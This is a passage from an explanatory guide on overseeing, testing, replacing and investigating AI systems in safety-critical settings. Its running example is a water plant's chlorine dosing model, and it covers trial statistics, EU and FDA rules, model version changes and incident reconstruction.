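In shadow mode the old controller still runs the plant, so the model's proposals have no effect on the water. This makes the trial safe, but it doesn't test how the model responds to the results of its own actions.

Suppose the chlorine level is 2.0 mg/L, the target is 2.4, and new chlorine takes 6 minutes to reach the probe. The model makes a proposal every 2 minutes without accounting for what it has already ordered. In shadow mode, it proposes a rise of 0.4 at 0, 2 and 4 minutes, and each proposal looks right because the level is still 2.0. If the model controlled the pump, it would order a total rise of 1.2 before the probe detected any change, and the level would rise toward 3.2 mg/L.

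Replaying old data has the same weakness, because the recorded readings can't respond to a new dose. A simulator can respond, but only as accurately as its designers understand the pipes and pumps. The approved-action stage is the first real test, so the plant should begin it with small changes and wait for each to take effect before allowing the next.

*The Statistical Compass* (2026) points out that once users adapt to a deployed system, the model becomes part of the process that produces the data. For example, operators who know that a model monitors for low chlorine may test the water less often. A shadow trial won't reveal this change, because operators have no reason to test less while the model's output is hidden.

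*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a homelessness prevention project that tested a model's accuracy first and planned a separate randomised trial to measure whether help kept people housed. In the first trial, the model listed 100 people at risk of becoming homeless within a year, while officials went on choosing whom to help in the usual way. Over roughly the next year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services, which matched the accuracy the researchers expected. But only 12 people on the list had received help with their rent, and the trial couldn't show whether help would have kept the others housed.

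### How much a trial can prove

A trial without failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1 per cent. If the true rate were any higher, 3,000 trials would pass without a failure less than 5 per cent of the time. A single failure in *n* trials raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the plant would need about 4,700 trials in total to bring it back to 0.1 per cent.

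Small trials therefore prove very little. Taneja and Weber criticise the common rule that an agent may act alone after ten clean approvals. Ten successes can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9 per cent (the shortcut, which is less accurate for small numbers, gives 30). They calculate that operators would need 3 to 15 times as much evidence to meet their own stated tolerance for risk. By the same arithmetic, the 26 quiet days in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* can't rule out a false alarm on about one day in nine.

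At five dose changes a day, the water plant would need 600 days to complete 3,000 trials. In shadow mode, the AI could make a proposal every 2 minutes and reach 3,000 in just over four days, but those trials would be far from independent. Four mild days in April would include no heatwave and perhaps only a handful of different situations. Pooling 20 plants would be better, giving 3,000 real dose changes in 30 days, but a single month still covers only one season.

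The plant may also benefit from a separate claim for each kind of situation. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a planned benchmark for AI agents that manage computer networks, calculates that showing a damage rate below 1 per cent takes a few hundred runs for each combination of conditions. Heatwaves don't happen often enough to provide that many runs, so most of the evidence about them will have to come from simulation.

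Engineers can also mislead themselves by restarting the count after each failure. A model that fails exactly 0.1 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. Over ten separate attempts, the chance of at least one clean run rises to about 40 per cent. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a bound on the chance of meeting a kind of failure that testing has not yet revealed. The bound stays valid however often the team looks at the results, and testing can stop once it drops below a chosen limit. In its simplest form, the method still requires independent test cases from an unchanging source, which a river doesn't provide.

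The plant has to interpret clean results at the approved-action stage with particular care because the reviewer helped produce them. If the model made 3,000 proposals and reviewers rejected 12 bad ones, the water stayed safe but the model failed 12 times. The plant has to count the model's proposals, including any bad ones the reviewers missed, before it removes the reviewer.

At five proposals a day, even a model that meets the 0.1 per cent limit could make a bad one every 200 days. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that black-box tests give very low confidence in a model, so the design also needs highly reliable guards. A successful trial is a reason to ask people for fewer approvals, but never to remove the independent monitor.

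### What EU law requires at the design stage

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Once Article 14 applies, the provider must identify these measures before it sells the system or puts it into service.

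The overseers must be able to override an output and to interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state. At the waterworks, a stop button should therefore put the chlorine pump on its fixed setting rather than cut its power. The article requires human approval only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, delayed the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Machinery now follows its own regulation, which must include equivalent requirements by 2 August 2028.

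The National Law Review notes that Annex III includes critical infrastructure, so the Act's high-risk rules will probably apply to a water plant from December 2027. They cover the dosing model if it is a safety component of the water supply. The amended definition excludes AI that only improves performance or convenience but includes any component whose failure endangers health, so a model that can overdose drinking water probably qualifies.

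### Adding oversight to a system already in use

If the model has been setting doses alone for a year, people are already exposed to the risk, so the build order has to change. The monitor and fallback should come first because they can limit the harm from a bad dose even before anyone understands why the model set it.

1. **Find the AI.** CISA advises operators to list their AI components and everything that relies on them. Some industrial devices now arrive with AI built in, so the plant may have more than it thinks. Contracts should let the operator switch these features off.
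2. **Install the monitor and test the fallback.** The old dosing rule may no longer suit the plant if someone has fitted a stronger pump, and operators may be out of practice.
3. **Start the record.** Older equipment often lacks standard data formats. If the pump controller can't export its settings, a separate meter on the chlorine pipe can at least record what the pump delivers.
4. **Reduce the model's authority.** The model goes back to giving advice, or to approved action if the gate is ready. If there are too few reviewers, they can begin with the largest changes.
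5. **Close the old route.** Engineers remove the model's direct login to the pump.

The law also affects when to add a gate. The amended Act covers high-risk systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after the duties begin, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Adding a gate in 2028 might count as a significant change and bring the whole system under the Act. Some companies therefore have a reason to add the gate before December 2027, which is better than leaving an old system unchanged to avoid the Act.

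The plant also has no recent baseline, because the model has affected every reading for a year. Engineers could get one by running the fallback in randomly chosen weeks, and then compare those weeks with weeks under the model.

The plant should count trials only from the day it starts keeping a record, because nobody recorded the model's earlier proposals or checked their effects. A year without complaints could include many doses that were wrong by too little to make anyone ill. At five changes a day, the model has already made about 1,825 dose changes, which would put the upper bound on its failure rate at about 0.16 per cent if all of them had been free of errors.

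## Replacing or updating the model

Evidence about a model's reliability applies only to that model and its settings. If the supplier of the water plant's dosing model releases a new version, the plant's year of records covers only the old version. The gates, the monitor and the audit trail can mostly stay if the engineers connected them in a way that lets the model be replaced.

### What an interface can hold constant

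An interface is the set of rules for messages between two parts of a system. In a modular design, the rest of the plant communicates with the model only through its interface, so engineers can replace the model without rewriting the approval screen or the pump software.

| What the interface fixes | Rule at the water plant | Fault it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Data format | Each proposal has separate named fields for the dose and the expected rise | The approval screen shows one figure in place of the other |
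| Units | Grams an hour, with the unit written in every message | A new model works in kilograms, and the pump reads its 0.04 as 0.04 grams instead of 40 |
| Time limits | One message every 2 minutes, even when the model proposes no change | A slow model sends proposals for conditions that have passed |
| Permitted actions | The model can propose changes to the extra chlorine feed and nothing else | A model with wider abilities changes an alarm setting |
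| Error signals | "No change needed" and "unable to propose" are different messages | A missing reading looks like a decision to keep the dose |

Software can check all of this on every message, but it can't check whether the proposals are right. Two models could obey every rule and still fail differently, one by proposing too much chlorine in storms and the other by proposing too little in heatwaves.

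A field can also keep its format while its meaning changes. Suppose the old and new models both attach a confidence score to each proposal. At a score of 0.9, the old model may be right nine times in ten and the new one only seven times in ten. A gate that accepts scores of 0.9 or higher would let through these proposals from both models.

### Better on average, worse in some cases

Suppose engineers run both versions on 10,000 recorded cases and find that accuracy has risen from 95 to 97 per cent.

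| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| **Old model wrong** | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| **Total** | 9,700 | 300 | 10,000 |

The new model fixes 400 of the old model's errors but gets 200 cases wrong that the old model got right. These 200 cases, called negative flips, make up 2 per cent of all cases and two-thirds of the new model's errors.

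Engineers can't tell from accuracy figures alone how many new errors a replacement model makes. On 10,000 cases, accuracy would rise from 95 to 97 per cent if the new model fixed 200 errors and made no new ones, or if it fixed all 500 and made 300 new ones. Engineers have to compare the two models case by case.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested real updates to small language models. The old versions had solved between 121 and 296 of a set of short programming problems, and each update broke between 17 and 40 of those solutions. Every update therefore broke at least 5.7 per cent of the working answers (17 ÷ 296). These models are far weaker than today's best, so the rate may not apply to newer ones.

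In one example, a math problem asks how much a teacher earns in a week from 5 classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday, with 15 students per class each paying $15. The old version of the model Qwen correctly answered $7,425. The new version answered $2,925, which is the total for only one weekday and Saturday.

Engineers cannot catch every negative flip by checking only the cases where the old model had low confidence. Sheng and Lu found that the old model's confidence explains only part of which cases flip, and explains less as tasks get harder. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that flips can affect even high-confidence cases and are most likely when the new model has to learn extra categories.

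Developers can reduce flips by training the new model to imitate the old one or by combining several models. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes another approach, which is to keep the old model running and choose between the two models' answers in each case. The difficulty is knowing which answer to choose, so Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs of a flip. On multiple-choice questions, the best sign was low confidence in the new model. On code and harder maths, it often helped to measure how improbable the new model's answer was according to the old model. No sign worked best for every update, and some require internal data that suppliers of hosted models don't expose.

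The water plant can use a cruder method, in which people examine only the cases where the two models disagree. If each case has one right answer, these cases include every negative flip. In the example, the models disagree in 600 to 700 cases, depending on how often they give the same wrong answer in the 100 cases that both get wrong. People can therefore find all 200 negative flips without examining the other cases, which number at least 9,300.

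### What reviewers learned from the old model

Gagan Bansal and colleagues pointed out in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) that people who work with an AI gradually learn when to trust it. They reported that this knowledge can greatly improve a team's results, and argued that developers should keep updates compatible with it.

An update can make some of that knowledge wrong, so more errors can reach the water even if the new model makes fewer. Suppose the old model makes 500 errors and the new one makes 300, of which 200 are of kinds the reviewer hasn't seen before. If the reviewer catches 90 per cent of familiar errors but only 40 per cent of unfamiliar ones, 500 × 0.1 = 50 errors get past with the old model and 100 × 0.1 + 200 × 0.6 = 130 with the new one.

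If the reviewer catches 80 per cent of the new errors, the number missed is the same as before the model was replaced. With enough practice to catch 90 per cent of both kinds, the reviewer would miss only 30 errors, so the danger is greatest in the first weeks.

The 90 and 40 per cent figures are invented, and there is little recent research to replace them with. Sheng and Lu suggest sending likely flips to a human reviewer, but they measured models, not reviewers. The comparison of two versions of a mammogram AI is somewhat relevant. The newer version improved only on cancers that screening had already found, so an update can raise accuracy mainly in cases where people needed the least help.

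### When the new model admits doubt less often

Some approval gates send a case to a person only if the model flags it as uncertain. Otherwise, the action goes ahead.

Models differ widely in how often they guess, rather than say they don't know, when they can't answer a factual question correctly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this rate. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

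Suppose the old and new models in the 10,000 cases had the lowest and highest of these rates.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases it can't get right | 500 | 300 |
| Share of these in which it guesses | 4% | 59% |
| Wrong actions that go ahead | 20 | 177 |
| Cases it refers to a person | 480 | 123 |

The more accurate model lets through nearly nine times as many wrong actions. To let through only 20, it would need an accuracy of about 99.7 per cent, or no more than 34 failures in the 10,000 cases. The reviewers' queue also shrinks by about three-quarters, which a manager could easily mistake for progress.

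A swap in the other direction, from a model that guesses 59 per cent of the time to one that guesses 4 per cent, raises referrals from 205 to 288. The gate is safer, but reviewers have 40 per cent more work and may not have the capacity for it.

These rates come from general-knowledge questions and depend on how much effort the tester told each model to use, so a plant would have to measure its own. The plant can also rely less on the model's uncertainty by referring cases to a person for reasons that software outside the model can check, such as two probes that disagree or an unusually large dose. Those reasons still apply after the model is replaced.

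Developers can also make a model abstain more often without changing its remaining answers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* describes a method that keeps the answering model and adds a check that can only replace an answer with "don't know". The method sets the check's threshold by counting how many correct answers it would withhold on separate test cases. At an approval gate, a withheld correct answer usually means a few extra minutes of work for a reviewer.

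### A controlled replacement

The water company could replace the dosing model in seven steps. Before the new model controls any pumps, the company should reset the thresholds, train the reviewers and test switching back to the old model.

1. **Pin the version in use.** Version pinning means fixing the exact model and settings, so that they change only by a deliberate, recorded decision. On the plant's own server, engineers can check the model's digital fingerprint. They can't do that with a supplier's hosted model, so they should request a dated version and run the same test cases through it every morning to catch a silent change.
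2. **Replay past cases.** The new model gets the recorded inputs, and engineers read every negative flip. One overdose that would have passed 4.0 mg/L matters more than a hundred trivial ones. If the model's answers vary from run to run, engineers should also run the old model twice, because some apparent flips will be chance.
3. **Run the new model in shadow mode.** The old model stays in charge while people examine the disagreements.
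4. **Reset the thresholds.** The monitor's switching point of 3.5 mg/L depends on the pump and the probes, so it stays. Thresholds that depend on the model need new values. If the warmest water in the new model's training data was 22°C instead of 24°C, proposals should go to a person from 22°C upwards.
5. **Retrain the reviewers.** The flips from the replay and the shadow trial make good lessons, and software can plant similar errors in the queue. The approval screen should show which version made each proposal.
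6. **Test the way back.** Engineers switch one plant to the new model and back again while the fallback controller runs the pump, and they time it.
7. **Release the model to a few plants.** Two of the 20 plants, both with stable water, go first. Reviewers approve even the small changes that the old model could make alone.

Steps 2 and 3 can find common flips but will miss rare ones. If 30 recorded heatwave cases contain no negative flips, the true rate in heatwaves could still be almost 10 per cent, by the 3/*n* rule. The first summer with a new model therefore warrants extra review, even if the model's average results are good.

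Pinning also has a drawback, because a pinned model keeps its faults. The company could put off an update that fixes a serious error to avoid testing it. It needs a date for reviewing each pinned version and a faster process for urgent fixes. Under that process, the new version might only give advice until the full replay is complete.

Going back to the old model takes more than a saved copy. If engineers changed the data format for the new model, the old one may be unable to read the plant's messages. Approved proposals from the new model may still be waiting to run, so the commit adapter should reject any command from a version no longer in use. Reviewers also need to know about the switch, or they will once again look for the wrong model's mistakes.

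The simplest precaution is to keep the old model running in shadow mode for the first few months. This keeps it compatible with the plant's data, and comparing the two models' outputs continues to show where their decisions differ. The company should also decide beforehand what would trigger a return to the old model, because managers who chose the new one will be tempted to keep it running after a bad week.

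### When the model disappears

All seven steps assume that the company chooses when to switch. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and they did not return until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The Brennan Center (2026), a US law and policy institute, describes the episode as a chaotic ban on foreigners using the new Claude Fable 5. Pinning would not have helped customers, because it fixes which version they request but does not ensure that the supplier still offers it.

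The models were unavailable for 19 days. If a controlled replacement takes a plant ten weeks, running on the fallback for 19 days is much better than rushing in an untested model. But customers didn't know on 12 June how long the withdrawal would last, so a sensible plant would have switched to its fallback and started testing a replacement that same day.

Operators can't easily predict the next withdrawal either. The Trump administration reportedly finished a framework for the most advanced models in early August but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

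### Replacing Claude in US military systems

The US military had been using Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted that the contract allow all lawful uses. On 27 February 2026, the day before the US and Israel attacked Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to phase out Anthropic's products within six months.

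The phase-out took more than seven months. On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a report republished by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a spokesperson also confirmed this to a US trade publication. Ten days before the Pentagon's statement to the BBC, an appeals court had upheld its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Anthropic had won a separate case in California against broader federal restrictions.

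Accounts of the last weeks differ. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, who said on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the work had moved. He added that the work on Maven, the military's platform for organising intelligence, had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources said that the department was still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran, and that Maven was one of the ways people used it. Both accounts could be right if the department removed Claude from Maven before it removed it from other systems.

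Claude's role in Maven helps explain the delay. According to the BBC's sources, analysts fed data from Maven into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, said the delay shows that such models are "not just plug and play".

Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. Neither comment shows how often the new models made mistakes, and he gave no figures on that or on which kinds of image or report they got wrong. Some analysts may have spent two years learning where Claude went wrong, and they had to learn the new models' weaknesses during a war.

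### Keeping a second supplier ready

Michael also told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of who was right in the dispute, because the supplier could have fallen behind its competitors. The Pentagon now wants several models. A water company could prepare a second model in any of three ways.

| Arrangement | Main costs | Work left if the first supplier disappears |
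|---|---|---|
| A contract and a tested interface | Legal and engineering time | Every step from the replay onwards |
| The second model always in shadow mode | A second licence, and staff time to examine disagreements | Reviewer training and a limited release |
| The second model in charge of 2 of the 20 plants | Two sets of thresholds, reviewers who know both models, and perhaps worse doses at 2 plants | Extending the second model to the other 18 plants |

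The third arrangement also collects real evidence, though two plants would need 300 days to complete 3,000 trials. A company that waits for a crisis to start collecting it will have to rely on simulation and replayed data.

A second supplier adds risks. It needs a data feed from every plant, which gives attackers another target. It may also fail at the same time as the first. Export controls could cover two American suppliers at once, both products may run in the same data centre, and a smaller supplier's product may be a larger supplier's model under another name. The company should ask about all three possibilities before paying for a second supplier.

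For a small predictive model, it may be cheaper to keep a copy on the plant's own server, under a licence that outlasts the contract. If the supplier then withdrew the model, the plant could keep using it for dosing but would receive no more updates. Companies with the computers to run them can do the same with language models whose developers publish the trained parameters.

How much to spend on a second supplier depends on how well the organisation can work without the model. The example plant can go back to its old dosing rule, so it would lose only some accuracy and convenience. A second supplier is worth far more to an organisation that no longer has the staff or tools to work without a model.

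### Approving the bounds of future changes

Makers of regulated products face another delay, because the regulator may have to approve each significant change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices get changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), the edition in force, calls for a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The agency reviews the plan together with the device, and the company can then make the changes it covers without a new application for each one.

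Under FDA's 2024 edition of the same guidance, a plan should contain a limited number of specific changes that the company can test, such as retraining a model on new data or making it work with another brand of camera. The device must keep the same intended use. The company has to set pass marks in advance, and if a change fails them for a reason connected with the plan, the company records the failure and does not introduce the change.

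One of the agency's examples is software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software still detects nearly as many real emergencies. The agency does not specify numbers, so suppose that the original version detects 90 per cent of emergencies and the plan allows a drop of 2 percentage points. If the retrained version detects 89 per cent in a test, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 87 to 91, it fails, because its true rate could be below 88.

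In a second scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The plan did not mention this improvement, so the company needs a new application before it can advertise the ability. A company that departs from its plan can face seizure of its products or a court order.

The 2024 edition recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version. Comparing it only with the latest would allow a slow decline. If each update could lower the detection rate by up to 2 percentage points, five updates could take it from 90 to 80 per cent without failing a test.

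A new model can meet the required average score and still produce negative flips, which are errors on cases the old model got right. For example, both versions might detect 900 of 1,000 emergencies, while the new one misses 60 that the old one caught. The guidance partly addresses this by recommending that companies state which high-risk groups and difficult cases they will test separately. It also recommends that they state whether they will rerun earlier patients' data on the new model and tell people about clinically meaningful differences. Companies don't have to follow these recommendations, but FDA expects them to follow any plan it has authorised.

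Change plans suit companies that retrain their own models. They fit less well when a device uses an outside developer's large language model, because the device maker can't describe an update that the developer hasn't announced. In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA asks how device makers should detect and evaluate changes to outside models, and names change plans as one possible way to manage them. FDA also raises the possibility of a confidential file on each outside model, which the developer would give to the agency and device makers could refer to in their applications.

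FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is not guidance, even in draft form. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, so there is still some time to settle the rules.

A water company could agree a similar plan with its regulator. The plan might allow the company to retrain the dosing model each spring on the previous year's data, provided forecasts are no worse in any season, negative flips stay below 1 per cent and no replayed dose would take the water past 4.0 mg/L. The 200 flips in the earlier example would exceed the limit on negative flips, even though accuracy rose by 2 points. A new supplier, a stronger pump or permission to make larger changes without approval would fall outside the plan and need a new decision.

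## Reconstructing what happened after an incident

Suppose the water company fits a stronger pump without getting that new decision. One afternoon in July, chlorine in the water leaving the plant reaches 4.3 mg/L, above the limit of 4.0. A reviewer had approved the dose, and the independent monitor switched to the fallback controller, but too late. The investigators don't yet know that the pump matters. Their work has six steps:

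1. Make the system safe, so that nobody else comes to harm.
2. Preserve the evidence, starting with whatever will disappear soonest.
3. Build a timeline from all the records, with the clocks corrected.
4. List rival explanations before settling on one.
5. Test each explanation against a record that would look different if it were wrong.
6. Recommend changes, and give someone the job of checking that they work.

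The first two steps often conflict, because the quickest way to restore service can erase the traces of the failure.

### Restoring service without destroying evidence

By 14:49 the monitor has switched the pump to the fallback controller, and operators divert the strong water to a holding tank if they can. The plant still has to supply a town, so nobody can close it for a month to preserve evidence.

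A technician should copy the pump controller's memory before anyone restarts the controller. The memory holds its last few hundred actions, and an engineer who restarts it to get the model running again could erase the only record of when the pump acted. Chlorine in a water sample also disappears quickly, and US testing rules allow only 15 minutes to measure it. Camera footage and rolling logs may last a few days. If a supplier hosts the model, the company should ask the supplier in writing to keep its records and the exact model version that was running.

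Spare equipment removes much of the conflict between restoring service and preserving evidence. If the water plant has a second pump controller, technicians can install it and set the original aside, still powered, for the investigators. Without a spare, they have to copy what they can and accept that a restart may lose the rest, because restoring the water supply matters more than keeping a complete record.

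According to ExecutiveGov, participants at a US government workshop warned that isolating one computer may not contain an AI agent that can reach many tools and services. They discussed withdrawing the agent's credentials as another way to contain it. Doing so also helps investigators because it leaves the agent's files unchanged.

### What Article 73 requires

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The dosing model will probably count as high-risk from December 2027. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must do so within 15 days of learning of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. The limit is 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of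 critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Freshfields. The first report can be incomplete.

The provider must then investigate without delay. It must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but the article does not require their permission. The notice requirement applies only to investigations, so on a plain reading the plant can switch to its fallback immediately in an emergency.

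That wording seems to leave a gap, because a supplier could install a routine update the next morning, without investigating anything, and remove the version that failed. The water company can close the gap with a contract that requires the supplier to keep old versions.

The July overdose probably doesn't meet the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of fundamental rights. The level was slightly above the limit for 19 minutes, and nobody was ill. The company should preserve the evidence anyway, because illness could come to light weeks later.

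### Building the timeline

The investigators combine the audit trail with the control-room log, the probe readings and the pump controller's memory.

| Time | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | After a storm upstream, the model proposes an extra 120 grams an hour, to raise chlorine from 2.0 to 3.2 mg/L | Audit trail |
| 14:03 | The reviewer approves. The approval lasts until 14:08 and requires a flow within 10 per cent of 100,000 litres an hour | Audit trail |
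| 14:04 | The commit adapter checks these conditions and sends the command. The pump controller replies "accepted" | Audit trail |
| 14:15 | An operator halves the flow because the river is muddy | Control-room log |
| 14:20 | The pump starts adding the extra chlorine | Pump controller's memory |
| 14:26 | The chlorine level starts to rise | Probes |
| 14:45 | The level passes 3.5 mg/L | Probes |
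| 14:49 | The monitor switches to the fallback controller | Monitor's log |
| 14:51 | The level passes 4.0 mg/L | Probes |
| 14:55 | The level peaks at 4.3 mg/L | Probes |
| 15:10 | The level falls below 4.0 mg/L | Probes |

The pump controller's memory recorded the start of the extra feed at 14:18, but its clock was 2 minutes slow. The investigators can check this correction without relying on the controller's clock. New chlorine takes 6 minutes to reach the probes, which first detected a rise at 14:26, so the pump must have started at about 14:20.

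Without that memory, the investigators would probably have taken "accepted" to mean that the pump changed at 14:04. They would then have had to explain why the water showed no change for 22 minutes, and they might have blamed the probes.

### Five explanations for one overdose

At first, at least five explanations fit an overdose. Each predicts something different in a particular record.

| Explanation | Record that tests it | What the investigators find |
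|---|---|---|
| Bad sensor | The probe readings behind the proposal, against a hand test | Both probes and the hand test gave 2.0 mg/L |
| Model error | The proposal, against a calculation from the same readings | 120 grams an hour in 100,000 litres an hour is 1.2 mg/L, as the model predicted |
| Stale approval | The conditions of the approval, against the plant's state when the pump acted | The approval had expired 12 minutes earlier, and the flow had halved |
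| Lost rejection | The reviewer's decision, against what the pump did | The reviewer had approved this exact command |
| Failed valve | The pump's setting, against a meter on the chlorine pipe | The meter counted 58 grams of extra chlorine in 29 minutes, which matches 120 grams an hour |

A valve that let chlorine leak past the pump would have left every software record in order, and only the meter could reveal it.

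The stale approval and the lost rejection are easy to confuse, since in both cases the pump acts without valid permission. Deng and colleagues suggest tracing an action from decision to command, execution and effect, and looking for the first mismatch. An effect after a rejection points to software that ignores the decision. A command that runs late or in an outdated form points to scheduling. In July the decision and the command match, and the first mismatch is the 16 minutes between the command and the pump's action. Deng and colleagues caution that several faults can occur together, so the investigators shouldn't stop at the first one.

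The stale approval explains why the level was heading for 4.4 mg/L (2.0 + 2.4), but the monitor should have kept it at or below 4.0, so there was a second fault. The probe readings rose from 2.0 to 3.5 mg/L in about 19 minutes, or 0.08 a minute, faster than the 0.05 that the monitor's switching point was set for. A contractor had fitted the stronger pump in April, and nobody had lowered the switching point to match.

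### Running the event again

Investigators can also test an explanation by rerunning part of the system. Bindschaedler and colleagues define four modes of replay, each using fewer recorded parts than the one before. The table applies them to the July overdose, with a dosing model that runs on the plant's own server.

| Mode | What runs again | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
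| Playback | Nothing. The system displays the stored record | Which proposal and readings the system stored for the reviewer | Why the model made the proposal |
| Tool-Stub | The software steps, with recorded answers from the pump and other outside systems | Whether the same inputs lead to the same proposal, and whether changing one input changes it | How the real pump would have behaved |
| Retrieval-Stub | The same steps, with data fetched afresh. Other outside systems still give recorded answers | Whether the source data has changed since July | What the model received in July, if the data has changed |
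| Live Re-run | Everything, with real equipment | Whether the fault still occurs | Whether it occurred in the same way in July, because the river and the equipment have changed |

In Tool-Stub mode, the investigators give the model the stored readings, and it proposes 120 grams an hour again. They then change the flow to 50,000 litres an hour, and it proposes 60 grams. The model would have proposed a suitable dose if anyone had requested a new proposal after the flow changed.

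For Live Re-run they need a test rig with a dummy tank, because repeating the event at the plant could overdose the town again. They start the pump controller's self-test, send a command and find that the controller holds the command until the self-test ends. This supports the explanation for the delay, but the proof that a self-test was running at 14:04 comes from the controller's memory.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested only Playback. The recorded content matched its digital fingerprint in all 252,386 cases that had stored content, though 7.9 per cent of the translation records had no stored content. The matches show that the stored files were intact, but not that a reviewer's screen displayed them correctly, so the design also records which version of the software drew the screen. No replay can recover evidence outside the stored record, such as a phone call in which a colleague told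 the reviewer to hurry.

A language model can give a different answer when investigators rerun it with the same inputs. Even if they can turn off its built-in randomness, the arithmetic can still vary, because computers round their results and the order of addition affects the rounding. For example, with three significant figures, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A busy server may group requests differently from a quiet one and so add numbers in a different order. The resulting difference may be tiny, but it can change one word of the answer, which can change every word that follows.

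In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen language model the same prompt 1,000 times with random choice turned off and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical after they rewrote the calculations so that the grouping of requests no longer affected the results, but an outside investigator usually can't make a supplier do this.

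A failure to reproduce an output is weak evidence that the model never produced it. If a model makes a dangerous proposal once in 200 runs, 20 reruns will miss it about 90 per cent of the time (0.995²⁰). A small dosing model on the plant's own server is much easier to rerun exactly, provided the investigators also restore any state it had stored from earlier readings.

### Tempe, San Francisco and Minab

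Three real cases show how much depends on who holds the records.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving under software control killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path properly. The car's data contradicted the city's police chief, who had told the San Francisco Chronicle the day after the crash that it would have been hard to avoid in any driving mode.

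The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait a second before reacting, to avoid braking for false alarms. The operator had been looking down at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which is normally a safe response to a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the incident for Cruise and its owner, General Motors. Its January 2024 report included an engineering review, which found that the software had mistaken the collision with the pedestrian for a side impact.

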